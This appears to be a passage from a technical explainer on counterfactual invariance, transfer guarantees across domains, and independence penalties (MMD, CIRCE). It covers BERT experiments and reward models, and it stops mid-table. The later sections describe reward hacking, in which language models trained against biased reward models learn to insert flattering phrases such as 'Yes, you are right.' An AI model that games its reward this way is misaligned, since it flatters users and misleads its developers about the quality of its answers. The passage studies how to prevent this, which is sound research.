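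### Text, images and continuous inputs

The discrete theorem covers texts of limited length and digital images, because each can take only finitely many values. What it implies depends on how the analyst divides the input into variables. In the experiment that added "xxxxx" or "yyyyy" to common words, the altered review as a whole is an effect of Z. If we treat the review as a single variable, almost all models allow only constant invariant predictors. If we instead treat the original wording and the suffix as two variables, Z does not affect the wording, so every function of the wording is invariant. The experiment is an exception to the single-variable result because the software changed only the suffix.

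With ordinary text, the analyst has to assume such a division. A few reviews in which changing the genre also changes the general words of praise could be enough to rule out exact invariance.

For models with continuous variables, Fawkes and Evans leave the question open. *Nonparametric Bayesian networks are typically faithful* (2024) extends the results on faithfulness beyond discrete and Gaussian models, but the result about constant predictors does not hold for every continuous family. Suppose that Z does not affect C, N₁ or N₂, that a and b are different non-zero numbers, and that

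X₁ = C + aZ + N₁,  X₂ = C + bZ + N₂.

Z affects both inputs, but the combination bX₁ − aX₂ equals (b − a)C + bN₁ − aN₂, which does not contain Z, so any function of it is invariant. Such a combination exists for all these values of a and b. If Z is also independent of C, N₁ and N₂, a linear predictor is independent of Z only if the effects of Z cancel in this way, so passing the test does establish invariance for linear predictors in this model.

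### Assumptions that identify or limit the counterfactuals

In the linear model, independence implies invariance because Z shifts each input by the same amount in every case. A weaker assumption is enough in the binary example. Independence requires "copy" and "flip" to be equally common, so if an analyst can rule out one of them, the other is ruled out too, and invariance follows.

A causal graph alone does not provide such an assumption. Plecko and Bareinboim, in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), construct two models with the same graph and the same observed distribution that differ substantially in counterfactual fairness. Their proof holds even when there are no unobserved common causes.

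Recent work identifies counterfactuals by restricting how variables respond to their causes:

- *CAFE* (2026) assumes that the noise is additive, as in the linear example. Any two such models that fit the same data then differ only by constants, which cancel when one calculates a counterfactual.
- *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) uses mechanisms that are monotone in the noise. It can allow for an unobserved confounder if the analyst has an instrument, a variable that is independent of the noise and affects the outcome only through the outcome's recorded causes.
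- *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) combines observational data with two further environments that meet certain conditions.

These assumptions are harder to defend for text. Mouli and colleagues describe a sarcastic reviewer who writes in a positive tone about a disliked product and in a neutral tone about a liked one. A straightforward reviewer writes more positively about the liked product, so sentiment does not shift tone in the same direction for every reviewer.

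Another option is to calculate a range of answers, since the data do not determine a single one. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) did this for COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They sampled causal models that fitted the data and recorded how much the probability of a high score would change if a woman had been a man. For women charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences, the 95% interval ran from an increase of 8 percentage points to an increase of 47. For women charged with a felony who also had at most two prior offences, it ran from a decrease of 6 points to an increase of 31, so even the direction of the change is uncertain.

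The estimated effect of race on the score was exactly zero, although African-American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely to get a high score. The estimate was zero because the causal graph had no directed path from race to the score. An algorithm had partly inferred this graph from independences in the same data. So Rho and colleagues' finding that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race depends on the kind of inference that Fawkes and Evans question.

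### Edited pairs

Exact pairs X(z) and X(z′) would make these assumptions unnecessary. If the prediction were the same within each of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, an analyst could be 95% confident that it differs within fewer than about 0.3% of all pairs. Pairs can also help train an invariant model. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, pairs with the same content and different style are enough to recover the content, up to a reversible recoding.

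Exact counterfactual pairs are rarely available for natural text. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), which aims to make reward models ignore the length of an answer, gives the example of a response of length 100 and its counterfactual version of length 50. It acknowledges that one can't learn an exactly invariant reward model without such pairs, and uses the independence condition only to narrow the set of models that training can produce.

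People can write the missing versions, but Mouli and colleagues show that a sensible editor may overlook some. Suppose 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic. An editor who sees a positive review will assume the reviewer liked the product and write a negative version. If the reviewer was sarcastic and disliked the product, the true counterfactual is a neutral review. A model trained on the editor's pairs learns to treat positive and negative tones alike, but may still respond differently to a neutral one. Mouli and colleagues recommend giving editors all the likely interpretations instead of letting them guess the most likely one.

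Their numerical model shows how much such an editor can miss. When X = 1, the most likely explanation is that Z = −1 and U = 1, so the editor pairs 1 with 3. It likewise pairs −1 with −3, but it never pairs −1 with 1. The table compares two predictors.

| Output is 1 when X is | Marginal independence test | Editor's pairs | Predictions that changing Z would reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 or 3 | passes | fails | 80% |
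| 1 or 3 | fails | passes | 20% |

In this model, only constant predictors pass both tests, and these are exactly the invariant predictors. Incomplete pairs and an independence condition can therefore rule out different errors, but together they may not rule out every error in other models.

Language models can write counterfactual pairs cheaply. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, first to change a feature and then to restore it. As a check, they compared the scores of the original texts with the scores after the second rewrite. If the distribution of scores shifted, the rewriting changed something besides that feature. But an unchanged distribution does not prove that each pair is correct, and they accept that judging the quality of the rewrites is ultimately subjective.

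Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this problem by generating both texts themselves. They write down a causal model for, say, a job applicant's characteristics, and a language model turns these into a CV. To produce the counterfactual, they change one characteristic, work out its effects on the others, and run the language model again with the same template and persona and no randomness in its choice of words. The pairs are exact because they know the whole process that produced them. The pairs show how a predictor responds to synthetic CVs, but real applicants' CVs come from a process that nobody has written down.

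## What an invariant predictor guarantees in a new domain, and when the guarantee fails

In the first coin example, a classifier that uses the wording of a review is right 75% of the time in both domains, while one that uses the genre drops from 90% to 10%. Veitch and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, but it holds only if the domains differ in certain ways.

### Causally compatible domains

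Let P be the distribution in the training domain and Q the distribution in a new one. The two domains are causally compatible if they have the same causal graph and the same distribution of labels, P(Y) = Q(Y), and differ only in the selection rule or in the distribution of the confounder U. For example, books may be rare in the training data but common in the new domain, or the training data may include only films with many reviews while the new domain includes all films.

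Domains A and B of the coin example are causally compatible because, in both, half of the labels are positive and the wording matches the verdict 75% of the time. A website where reviewers write ironically would not be compatible with either, because a different process would turn verdicts into text.

The condition on P(Y) is restrictive because a rule that drops rarely reviewed films will often change the share of good ratings too. Veitch and colleagues impose it since a change in the mix of labels affects a predictor's error even when Y and Z are unrelated.

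### The transfer theorem

Veitch and colleagues prove that, under the conditions in the table, the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss in the training domain also has the lowest expected loss among invariant predictors in every causally compatible domain. The result applies when the loss is squared error or cross-entropy (which penalises a predictor for giving the true label a low probability).

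| Causal structure | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| Anti-causal | none |
| Causal, with selection | no confounding, and a purely spurious association |
| Causal, with confounding | no selection, a purely spurious association, and an additive effect of U on Y |

The proof for anti-causal data begins with the form of the best invariant predictor. For both losses, it is the expected label given the unaffected part of the input:

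f*(X) = E_P[Y | X_Z^⊥].

Writing x for a value of X_Z^⊥, Bayes' rule gives

P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / Σ_y′ P(x | y′) P(y′).

The right-hand side contains only P(Y) and P(X_Z^⊥ | Y). Causal compatibility keeps P(Y) the same. In the anti-causal graph, Y blocks every path from X_Z^⊥ to S and to U, so once we know the label, neither the selection rule nor the confounder tells us anything more about X_Z^⊥. If S̃ is the selection variable in the new domain, then

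P(X_Z^⊥ | Y) = P(X_Z^⊥ | Y, U, S = 1) = P(X_Z^⊥ | Y, U, S̃ = 1) = Q(X_Z^⊥ | Y).

Therefore P(Y | X_Z^⊥) = Q(Y | X_Z^⊥), and f* is the best invariant predictor in both domains. It also has the same error in both, because the joint distribution of X_Z^⊥ and Y does not change. In the coin example, a review with a = 1 has a 75% chance of a positive label in both domains.

The same argument works for causal data with selection as long as Y blocks the path from X_Z^⊥ to S. It fails if part of the text that Z influences also affects the label. In the earlier example, readers vote a review helpful because of its topic or its level of detail, and positive reviews tend to be more detailed. Among reviews on a useful topic, 70% are helpful under domain A's selection rule and 83% under domain B's. Half of all reviews are helpful in each sample, so the difference comes only from the selection rule.

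### Why confounding needs an additive effect

For causal data with confounding, Veitch and colleagues assume that

Y = g(X_Z^⊥) + g̃(U) + ξ,

where the noise ξ has an average of zero for every value of X_Z^⊥. Without selection, U and X_Z^⊥ are independent, so

E[Y | X_Z^⊥] = g(X_Z^⊥) + E[g̃(U)].

A change in the distribution of U can affect only the last term. But the average of Y is the same in both domains, and so is the average of g(X_Z^⊥), because U does not influence X_Z^⊥. The average of g̃(U) must therefore also be the same, so the best invariant predictor does not change.

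An interaction between U and X_Z^⊥ can reverse the best prediction. Suppose that half of all reviews discuss durability (a = 1), and that these are the helpful reviews for clothes (Y = a) but the unhelpful ones for books (Y = 1 − a). Half of the reviews are then helpful whatever the share of books. In a domain where 10% of reviews are about books, 90% of the reviews that discuss durability are helpful. In a domain where 90% are about books, only 10% of the reviews that discuss durability are helpful. These domains are causally compatible, yet nobody could learn from the first how to predict votes in the second.

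Additivity and a fixed P(Y) allow few changes in the distribution of the confounder U. If U has only two values and affects the label, only one distribution of U gives the required average of Y. In the confounded coin example, where Y copies either a or U with equal chance, raising P(U = 1) from 10% to 90% raises the share of positive labels from 30% to 70%, so the two domains are not causally compatible.

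This problem is easy to correct if the analyst knows the new average of Y. Additivity implies that

E_Q[Y | X_Z^⊥] = E_P[Y | X_Z^⊥] + E_Q[Y] − E_P[Y].

In the example, the chance of a positive label rises by 40 percentage points for both values of a, from 55% to 95% when a = 1 and from 5% to 45% when a = 0.

### Stable error without counterfactual invariance

If the domains differ only through selection on Y and Z, a predictor can have a stable error without being counterfactually invariant. Such selection leaves P(X | Y, Z) unchanged, and therefore also P(f(X) | Y, Z) for any predictor f. If f(X) ⊥ Z | Y in the training domain, this distribution is simply P(f(X) | Y). In any other domain e,

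P_e(f(X), Y) = Σ_z P(f(X) | Y, z) P_e(Y, z) = P(f(X) | Y) P_e(Y).

The equation no longer contains Z. If P_e(Y) is also the same as in training, then every expected loss that depends only on the prediction and the label is unchanged, and so are measures such as accuracy and cross-entropy.

Makar and D'Amour prove this for anti-causal data with a binary label and a binary Z. They write the total error as a weighted average of the errors in the four groups defined by Y and Z. Selection changes the weight of each value of Z within a label, but under the independence condition the errors for the two values are equal, so these weights don't matter. They see it as an advantage that the result doesn't use counterfactuals about attributes such as sex, because the meaning of those counterfactuals is open to dispute. The derivation above doesn't use the causal direction, so it also covers causal data.

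Suppose a classifier misjudges reviews by 20% of critics only when they review comedies, and reviews by another 20% only when they review romances. Changing the genre would change its prediction for 40% of reviews, so it is far from invariant. But if each group writes 20% of the reviews for every combination of verdict and genre, the classifier is wrong on 20% of reviews in every domain that selects only by verdict and genre. The guarantee fails if a website also selects by critic. On a site that published only comedy reviews by the first group, the classifier would always be wrong.

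The independence need not be exact. If the error rates for comedies and romances with the same verdict differ by at most 3 percentage points, the total error can differ by at most 3 points between any two such domains with the same P(Y). *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) proves a related bound that uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel-based distance between two distributions. The distance is measured between the distributions of the model's internal representations for the two values of Z, in a domain where Y and Z are independent. If it is at most τ, the expected loss in any other domain of the family exceeds the loss in that domain by less than 2τ. The proof assumes that the representation determines the label, which is a strong condition for noisy data.

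The result concerns error rates for each label, and other properties of a predictor can still change. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study a disease that becomes more common in one demographic group than in another while P(X | Y, Z) stays the same. They prove that a classifier that satisfies equalised odds before the change still satisfies it afterwards. Demographic parity generally does not survive, because the share of positive predictions in a group is

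π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR,

where π is the share of positive labels in the group, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In domain A, the predictor that follows the wording gives a positive label to 70% of cases with Z = 1 and 30% of cases with Z = 0. In domain B these figures are the other way round, although the predictor's error has not changed.

### When the invariant predictor is the best worst-case choice

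A stable error may still be high, but Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case error of all predictors, invariant or not, across the causally compatible domains. Their proof assumes that the conditions of the transfer theorem hold, the association is purely spurious, and each value of Z occurs with at least two different labels. They explain informally that a predictor that uses Z to lower its error when Y and Z are positively correlated will have higher error when they are negatively correlated.

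For anti-causal data with a binary label, a short proof uses the domain in which Y and Z are independent. A selection rule can produce this domain from the training data by including each case with a probability proportional to

P(y) P(z) / P(y, z),

which leaves P(Y) unchanged. In the new domain, Z provides no information about the label beyond what the unaffected part provides. If the association is purely spurious, the rest of the input doesn't either, so no predictor has a lower error there than f*. Since f* has the same error in every compatible domain, no other predictor can have a lower worst-case error. In the coin example, this domain is the original population, where no predictor is right in more than 75% of cases.

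The result can fail when the association is not purely spurious. Veitch and colleagues use the example X = AND(Y, Z), the earlier case of a review that contains the word "terrifying" exactly when the reviewer likes a horror film. The best invariant predictor in this example is a constant, even though a review with the word is certain to be positive in every causally compatible domain.

Suppose half the reviews in each domain are positive, and let q be the share of a domain's positive reviews that are about horror films. A rule that predicts a positive verdict exactly when the word appears is right in (1 + q)/2 of cases, compared with 1/2 for a constant prediction. If q is at least 20% in every domain, the rule is right in at least 60% of cases. If some domain may contain no positive horror reviews, the rule's worst-case accuracy is 1/2, the same as the constant's. Because the rule's error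 varies between domains, requiring a stable error would exclude it, even though it is at least as accurate as the constant in every domain.

Inputs that mix the label Y with the nuisance Z can also be harmful. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, construct an example in which Z equals aY plus noise, where a differs between domains, and the two inputs are Y − Z and Y + Z, each with its own noise. A predictor fitted where a = 1 and tested where a = −1 gives the true labels a lower probability than a predictor that ignores the inputs. This can still happen if the predictor is fitted where Y and Z are independent, because both inputs still depend on Z. Using only the sum of the inputs prevents it, because Z cancels and leaves 2Y plus noise.

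Puli and colleagues propose a different independence condition to avoid such failures. They look for a representation r(X), a summary of the input, with

Y ⊥ Z | r(X)

in the domain where Y and Z are independent. They prove that a predictor based on such a representation does at least as well as one that ignores the inputs, in every domain with the same P(Y) and P(X | Y, Z). They also show that if one of these representations captures everything the others reveal about the label once Z is known, it is the best of them in all of these domains at once.

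This condition allows some predictors that f(X) ⊥ Z | Y excludes. Suppose Z records which of two scanners took an image, and the disease is visible only in images from the sharper one. The condition allows a predictor to give a confident answer for sharp images and a probability of 50% for blurred ones. This predictor never does worse than one that ignores the image, but its error depends on how common each scanner is. Both conditions still rule out predictors that use the word "terrifying".

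A similar result holds for regression. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) describes a known theorem that a predictor that uses all direct causes of Y has the lowest worst-case squared error, provided that the mechanism behind Y stays the same and the noise is additive. The paper adds that this guarantee can fail if some causes are unrecorded, because their distribution given the recorded causes may change across domains. A confounder that interacts with the topic of a review creates the same difficulty.

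A predictor with lower training error can have a higher worst-case error. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) gives an example in which a selection rule chooses a predictor for its lower training error, but the chosen predictor has a worst-case squared error of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the rejected one.

### When the share of positive labels changes

Suppose only 10% of labels are positive in a new domain, compared with 50% in training. The predictor that follows the wording is still wrong on 25% of positive cases and 25% of negative ones, so its error remains 25%. But a predictor that always gives a negative label would now be wrong on only 10% of cases. The chance that a review with a = 1 is positive has fallen from 75% to 25%.

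If f(X) ⊥ Z | Y and selection depends only on Y and Z, the analyst can calculate the expected loss in the new domain by reweighting the training data:

R_Q(f) = Σ_y Q(y) E_P[ℓ(f(X), y) | Y = y] = E_P[w(Y) ℓ(f(X), Y)], with w(y) = Q(y)/P(y).

Every label in the new domain must also occur in training, since otherwise computing its weight would mean dividing by zero. The same weights correct the predicted probabilities. With a = 1, the odds of a positive label in training are 3 to 1. Multiplying them by w(1)/w(0) = 0.2/1.8 gives odds of 1 to 3, which is the correct probability of 25%.

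The formula requires Q(y), which is often unknown because the new cases have no labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate it from the predictions. They imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, that flags 5% of patients in January. For a binary classifier, their method amounts to solving

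share flagged = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR

for q, the new share of positive cases. In the coin example, the predictor that follows the wording flags 30% of cases in the new domain, which gives q = (0.30 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 10%.

Lipton and colleagues assume that P(X | Y) stays the same, which is false when the mix of genres changes within each verdict. However, the calculation uses only the distribution of the predictions given the label, which stays the same when f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. That distribution can change if the predictor follows Z. Suppose such a predictor has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in domain A. In the new domain, 10% of labels are positive, and Z matches the label in only 10% of cases for either label. The predictor then flags 82% of cases, and the formula gives an estimate of 90% positive when the true figure is 10%.

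### When selection acts on the input

Both guarantees assume that inclusion does not depend on the text once we know the label and Z. Suppose a second website filters reviews from domain A by their content, republishing 90% of those in which the wording and the genre indicate different labels and 10% of the others. The filter does not use the verdict, and half of the republished reviews are still positive.

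The filter produces covariate shift. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) explains that selection leaves P(Y | X) unchanged if the input blocks every path between S and Y. A predictor fitted to the whole input in domain A is therefore still the best one on the second website, where it follows the genre and is right in 79% of cases. The accuracy of the predictor that follows the wording falls from 75% to 40%, even though that predictor is counterfactually invariant and P(Y) has not changed.

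The filter does this by creating a new dependence between wording and genre. In domain A, the wording is right in 75% of cases for each combination of verdict and genre. On the second website, positive reviews with Z = 1 pass the filter mostly when their wording is misleading, because that is when wording and genre disagree. A filter need not use these features directly, since selecting on an effect of a collider is enough, as McMilin notes. A filter on review length could therefore cause a similar problem if verdict and genre both influence length.

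A filter on the input does not always harm the invariant predictor. If the filter used only the wording, the chance of a positive verdict given the wording would stay the same, and predictions from the wording would still be right in 75% of cases. An analyst who expects the selection rule to change therefore needs to know which parts of the input the new rule uses.

### When the new domain contains unseen combinations

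The stable-error result also requires overlap, meaning that every combination of Y and Z in the new domain must also occur in training. Otherwise, the independence test cannot compare predictions for the missing group. Makar and D'Amour assume that every label occurs with every value of Z in the training data.

Suppose the word "terrifying" appears only in positive reviews of horror films, and the training data contain no such reviews. A classifier can then treat the word as praise or as criticism and still pass every test on the training data. If 40% of the reviews on a new website are positive horror reviews containing the word, the classifier's accuracy there can differ by 40 percentage points depending on how it treats that word.

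The transfer theorem for anti-causal data does not itself require overlap, because a predictor that uses only the unaffected part of the input has the same error whatever combinations occur. An analyst who knew that genre influences the word "terrifying" could exclude that word in advance, but the training data provide no way to discover that influence.

Further assumptions can sometimes replace the missing data. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, use Waterbirds, a set of bird images in which the label is waterbird or landbird and the spurious feature is a background of water or land. They remove all waterbirds on land from the training data but include them in the test. Their model assumes that the label and the background contribute separate terms to the logarithm of the input's probability density:

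log p(x | y, z) = −E₁(x, y) − E₂(x, z) − log C(y, z),

where C makes the density integrate to 1. The contributions for the missing group then follow from the other three:

p(x | waterbird, land) ∝ p(x | landbird, land) × p(x | waterbird, water) / p(x | landbird, water).

Mahajan and colleagues assume that a change of background from water to land affects images of waterbirds in the same way as images of landbirds, so the effect can be learned from landbirds. They prove that this extrapolation works only for groups reachable by adding and subtracting observed groups. They also assume that every input has a positive density in every group. The word "terrifying" violates both assumptions, because it appears only when a positive verdict and the horror genre occur together.

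### What invariance costs when the association does not change

If the new data come from domain A again, the predictor that follows the wording is 15 percentage points less accurate than one that follows the genre, which is right in 90% of cases. On any given distribution, no invariant predictor can do better than the best unrestricted predictor for that distribution. Whether the loss in accuracy is worth accepting depends on how likely the association is to change.

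*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for methods that remove information about a protected attribute from a model's internal representation. Under idealised training, a model uses features related to the attribute only if they help predict the label. Removing those features therefore loses useful information when the test data have the same distribution as the training data. If the features don't help, the model already ignores them, so there is nothing to remove. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) presents the same argument for image analysis.

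Jones and colleagues tested this with five sets of medical images, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, and eleven combinations of data set and protected attribute. They split each set at random, so the training and test data had the same distribution. Compared with ordinary training, a method that removes information about the attribute left accuracy about the same or reduced it in both groups of patients. The largest losses occurred where the attribute was hard to recognise in the images. Jones and colleagues suggest that the signs of the attribute and the signs of the disease may be harder to separate there, so that removing the signs of the attribute also damages those of the disease.

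With limited data, an independence penalty can still help when Y and Z are unrelated in both training and test data. The best predictor then already satisfies the independence condition. Makar and colleagues prove for linear models that the penalty narrows the set of functions considered in training without excluding the best one, so the model may need fewer examples. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' theorem, which assumes unlimited data.

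If an analyst expects the next data set to resemble domain A with probability r and domain B otherwise, following the genre is right in 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) of cases on average. This exceeds the 75% from following the wording only if r is above 81%.

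## Training with independence penalties: classifiers and reward models

An analyst cannot train for counterfactual invariance directly with ordinary data, but can measure how far a predictor is from satisfying the independence signature. Veitch and colleagues add this distance to the training loss as a penalty.

### The marginal and conditional penalties

They measure the distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions P and Q. It looks for the function h whose average differs most between them:

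MMD(P, Q) = sup_h (E[h(V)] − E[h(W)]),

where V has distribution P, W has distribution Q, and h ranges over smooth functions of limited size. A kernel k, which measures how similar two values are, determines these functions. Nobody has to search for the best h, because the squared distance equals

E[k(V, V′)] + E[k(W, W′)] − 2E[k(V, W)],

where V′ and W′ are further independent draws from P and Q. With the Gaussian kernel, k(v, w) = exp(−(v − w)²/2σ²), the distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. Comparing averages would be a weaker check. If a classifier always outputs 0.5 for comedies and outputs 0 or 1 equally often for romances, the averages are equal but the MMD is not zero.

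For a binary Y and Z, the two penalties are

marginal = MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1)),

conditional = Σ_y MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = y), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = y)).

Training then minimises

average loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the causal structure determines which penalty to use. Veitch and colleagues chose MMD for concreteness and point out that other ways of enforcing independence would also work, such as training a second network to guess Z from the predictions.

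Domain A of the first coin example shows how the choice of penalty interacts with λ. Suppose predictors output only 0 or 1, the loss is the error rate, and k(0, 1) = 1/2. Then the MMD is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions.

| Predictor | Error | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Z | 10% | 1 | 2 |
| Follows a | 25% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Constant | 50% | 0 | 0 |

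With the conditional penalty, which is the right one here, the predictor that follows a has the lowest total for every λ above 0.075. With the marginal penalty, it has the lowest total only when λ is between 0.25 and 0.625. Above that range, the constant predictor ties for the lowest total with one that outputs 1 exactly when a equals Z, and whose output therefore flips whenever Z changes. The marginal penalty can thus help at moderate values of λ but do harm at high ones.

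Choosing λ is difficult without data from another domain. Accuracy on held-out data from domain A would favour λ = 0, since the penalty is meant to stop the model from using a pattern that works there. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) tried five weights between 1 and 100 for a baseline MMD method and kept the one that performed best. A developer without data from the new domain cannot do this, but can still check on held-out data whether the chosen independence holds.

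### Labels for Z and small batches

Both penalties compare groups with different values of Z, so every training example needs a label for Z or for a stand-in, such as a star rating in place of sentiment. After training, the predictor needs only the input. Neither penalty can remove the model's reliance on a spurious feature that nobody recorded.

The conditional penalty also needs many examples at once. Networks learn from small random batches, and each update estimates the penalty from a single batch. Suppose Z matches the label in 30% of cases and a batch contains 32 examples, 16 with each label. For each label, the penalty then compares about 5 predictions with about 11. Even if a classifier satisfies the condition exactly and labels half of each group positive overall, the two groups' rates within a batch will typically differ by about 27 percentage points by chance. With 1,024 examples,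 the batch size that Veitch and colleagues used, the typical difference is about 5 points. More labels or more values of Z make the groups smaller, and if Y is continuous, a batch may contain no two examples with the same label.

Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, avoid dividing the batch. Their method, CIRCE (Conditional Independence Regression Covariance), handles continuous variables such as angles and positions. It uses a result that Daudin published in 1980. Let φ(X) be the network's internal representation of the input. Then φ(X) is independent of Z given Y exactly when

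E[g(φ(X)) (h(Z, Y) − E[h(Z, Y) | Y])] = 0

for all functions g and h with finite variance. The difference in the inner brackets is the part of h that Y does not predict. The whole expression equals the covariance of g and h given Y, averaged over Y. A positive covariance for some labels could cancel a negative one for others, but because h may depend on Y, some choice of h picks out only the labels with a positive covariance and reveals the dependence.

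The term E[h(Z, Y) | Y] does not depend on the network, so CIRCE estimates it once, before training, with a regression on held-out data. During training, it penalises the covariance between φ(X) and the regression's residuals, using the whole batch. The criterion that Quinzan and colleagues use to train invariant predictors needs three regressions, two of which must be repeated in every batch because the representation keeps changing.

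Pogodin and colleagues compared CIRCE with Quinzan and colleagues' criterion and with a simpler method that penalises the covariance between ordinary regression residuals. In simulations where each variable was a single number, all three made predictions almost insensitive to Z, with about the same error. When Y had 20 dimensions, Quinzan and colleagues' criterion failed completely, and the residual method lost more accuracy than CIRCE did.

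They also trained networks to predict the vertical position of a shape in an image. The shape's horizontal and vertical positions were correlated in training but not in the test. When the horizontal position depended on the square of Z, CIRCE had the lowest test error and the residual method did poorly. A variable distributed symmetrically around zero has no covariance with its own square, so linear residuals miss this dependence. On photographs of faces, where the task was to estimate the camera angle regardless of the lighting, CIRCE was only slightly better than the criterion of Quinzan and colleagues. The researchers introduced the association themselves in all of these tests. CIRCE also enforces only the conditional independence, so it does not suit confounded causal data.

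### The 2021 experiments with text

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT. Their first test used the Amazon clothing reviews with added suffixes, in which Z matched the label in 30% of cases. They trained the model on 13,315 reviews, each cut to its first twenty tokens (words or pieces of words), to predict whether the reviewer gave at least four stars. This task is anti-causal, so the conditional penalty is the right one.

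With the conditional penalty, swapping the suffixes changed the predicted label for 1.4% of the test reviews, and the penalty had little effect on accuracy. With the marginal penalty, the lowest rate was 2.8%. Strong marginal penalties also made the predicted probabilities more stable but greatly reduced accuracy, much as in the coin example.

The result is encouraging because the penalty compares only distributions, while the swap tests individual predictions. But the test is favourable because the software altered every review in the same way, which makes it unlikely that responses to Z cancel out.

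Two further tests used ordinary review text, with the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment:

- In the anti-causal test, the label was whether the product had the category tag "Clothing", which boots, for example, often lack. Veitch and colleagues selected 157,616 training reviews so that the tag and the sentiment were associated.
- In the causal test, the label was whether a review had received more than a certain number of helpfulness votes. They created the association by using different thresholds for positive and negative reviews, and trained on 58,393 of them.

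The different thresholds make sentiment a direct cause of the label, which is not confounding. The marginal condition still applies because the label is a collider between topic and sentiment. However, Veitch and colleagues also dropped some reviews with no helpfulness votes. This is selection on an effect of the text, which their theorem for confounded data excludes. It could have made topic and sentiment somewhat dependent.

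In both tests, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions change less when the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. In the anti-causal test, the marginal penalty made predictions change more than they did with no penalty.

They then varied the association in the test data. The accuracy of the unpenalised models fell sharply as the association moved away from its value in training. When sentiment matched the helpfulness label in 80% of cases, compared with 30% in training, the unpenalised model did worse than guessing. Models with the matching penalty were more accurate in the new domains and somewhat less accurate in the original one.

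The last test used an association that the researchers had not planted, between contradictions and negation words in the MNLI data set. Each example in MNLI is a pair of sentences, and the task is to say whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Veitch and colleagues let Z record whether a negation word was present and measured accuracy in whichever group defined by Y and Z the model did worst on. The conditional penalty greatly improved this worst-group accuracy and only slightly reduced overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not improve worst-group accuracy. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

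### Penalties for reward models

Later researchers applied the same penalties to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer someone preferred. It learns a score r by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so the preferred answer tends to score higher.

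Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If the score depends on a spurious feature such as length or flattery, this training reinforces the feature whether or not the answers get better, a problem called reward hacking.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues at Meta and the University of Chicago add an MMD penalty to the reward model's loss. For a feature with many values, such as length, they divide the answers into bins and add up the MMD between every pair of bins. They derive only the marginal version of the penalty from their causal graph, but they also test a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers.

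Their test of sycophancy used 1,727 examples in which the user asks a question, suggests an answer and expresses doubt. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen answer with 80% probability and to the start of the rejected one with 20% probability. They trained Llama-3 8B, a small language model from 2024, with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt.

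| Reward model | Prompts for which all 50 answers contained the phrase |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

These percentages exaggerate the change in a typical answer. If every answer contained the phrase with the same probability, independently of the others, that probability would be 99.8% with no penalty, 99.1% with the marginal penalty and 96.8% with the conditional one. Prompts differ, so the last figure could be much lower. The published percentage is compatible with anything from about 20% to 98%. The suggested answer in these prompts was also correct, so the test measures reliance on a planted phrase more than willingness to flatter users at the expense of the truth.

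### Whether theory predicts the better penalty

The conditional penalty did better because of how the researchers planted the phrase. An answer's content determined whether it was labeled as chosen, and that label determined how likely the phrase was to appear. This is the chain X_Z^⊥ → Y → Z, in which conditioning on Y blocks the path. A reward model that scored only correctness would satisfy the conditional test but fail the marginal one, because 80% of the answers with the phrase were chosen, compared with 20% of those without it.

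The causal graph in *Beyond Reward Hacking* describes a different process, in which the spurious feature influences the label because annotators like being flattered. The label is then a collider, so the marginal condition is correct. The experiment therefore agrees with the theory of Veitch and colleagues, but it gives little reason to prefer the conditional penalty when real annotators reward flattery.

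A second experiment used preference pairs made from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon reviews. Each prompt asked for the sentiment of a review, and the correct answer was chosen over the incorrect one. In the training data, every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table gives averages over three concepts for each data set. A bias of zero means that mentioning the concept does not make the model more or less likely to answer "positive".

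| Data set | Penalty | Accuracy without the concept | Accuracy with the concept | Average size of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | none | 69.0% | 70.1% | 13.9 |
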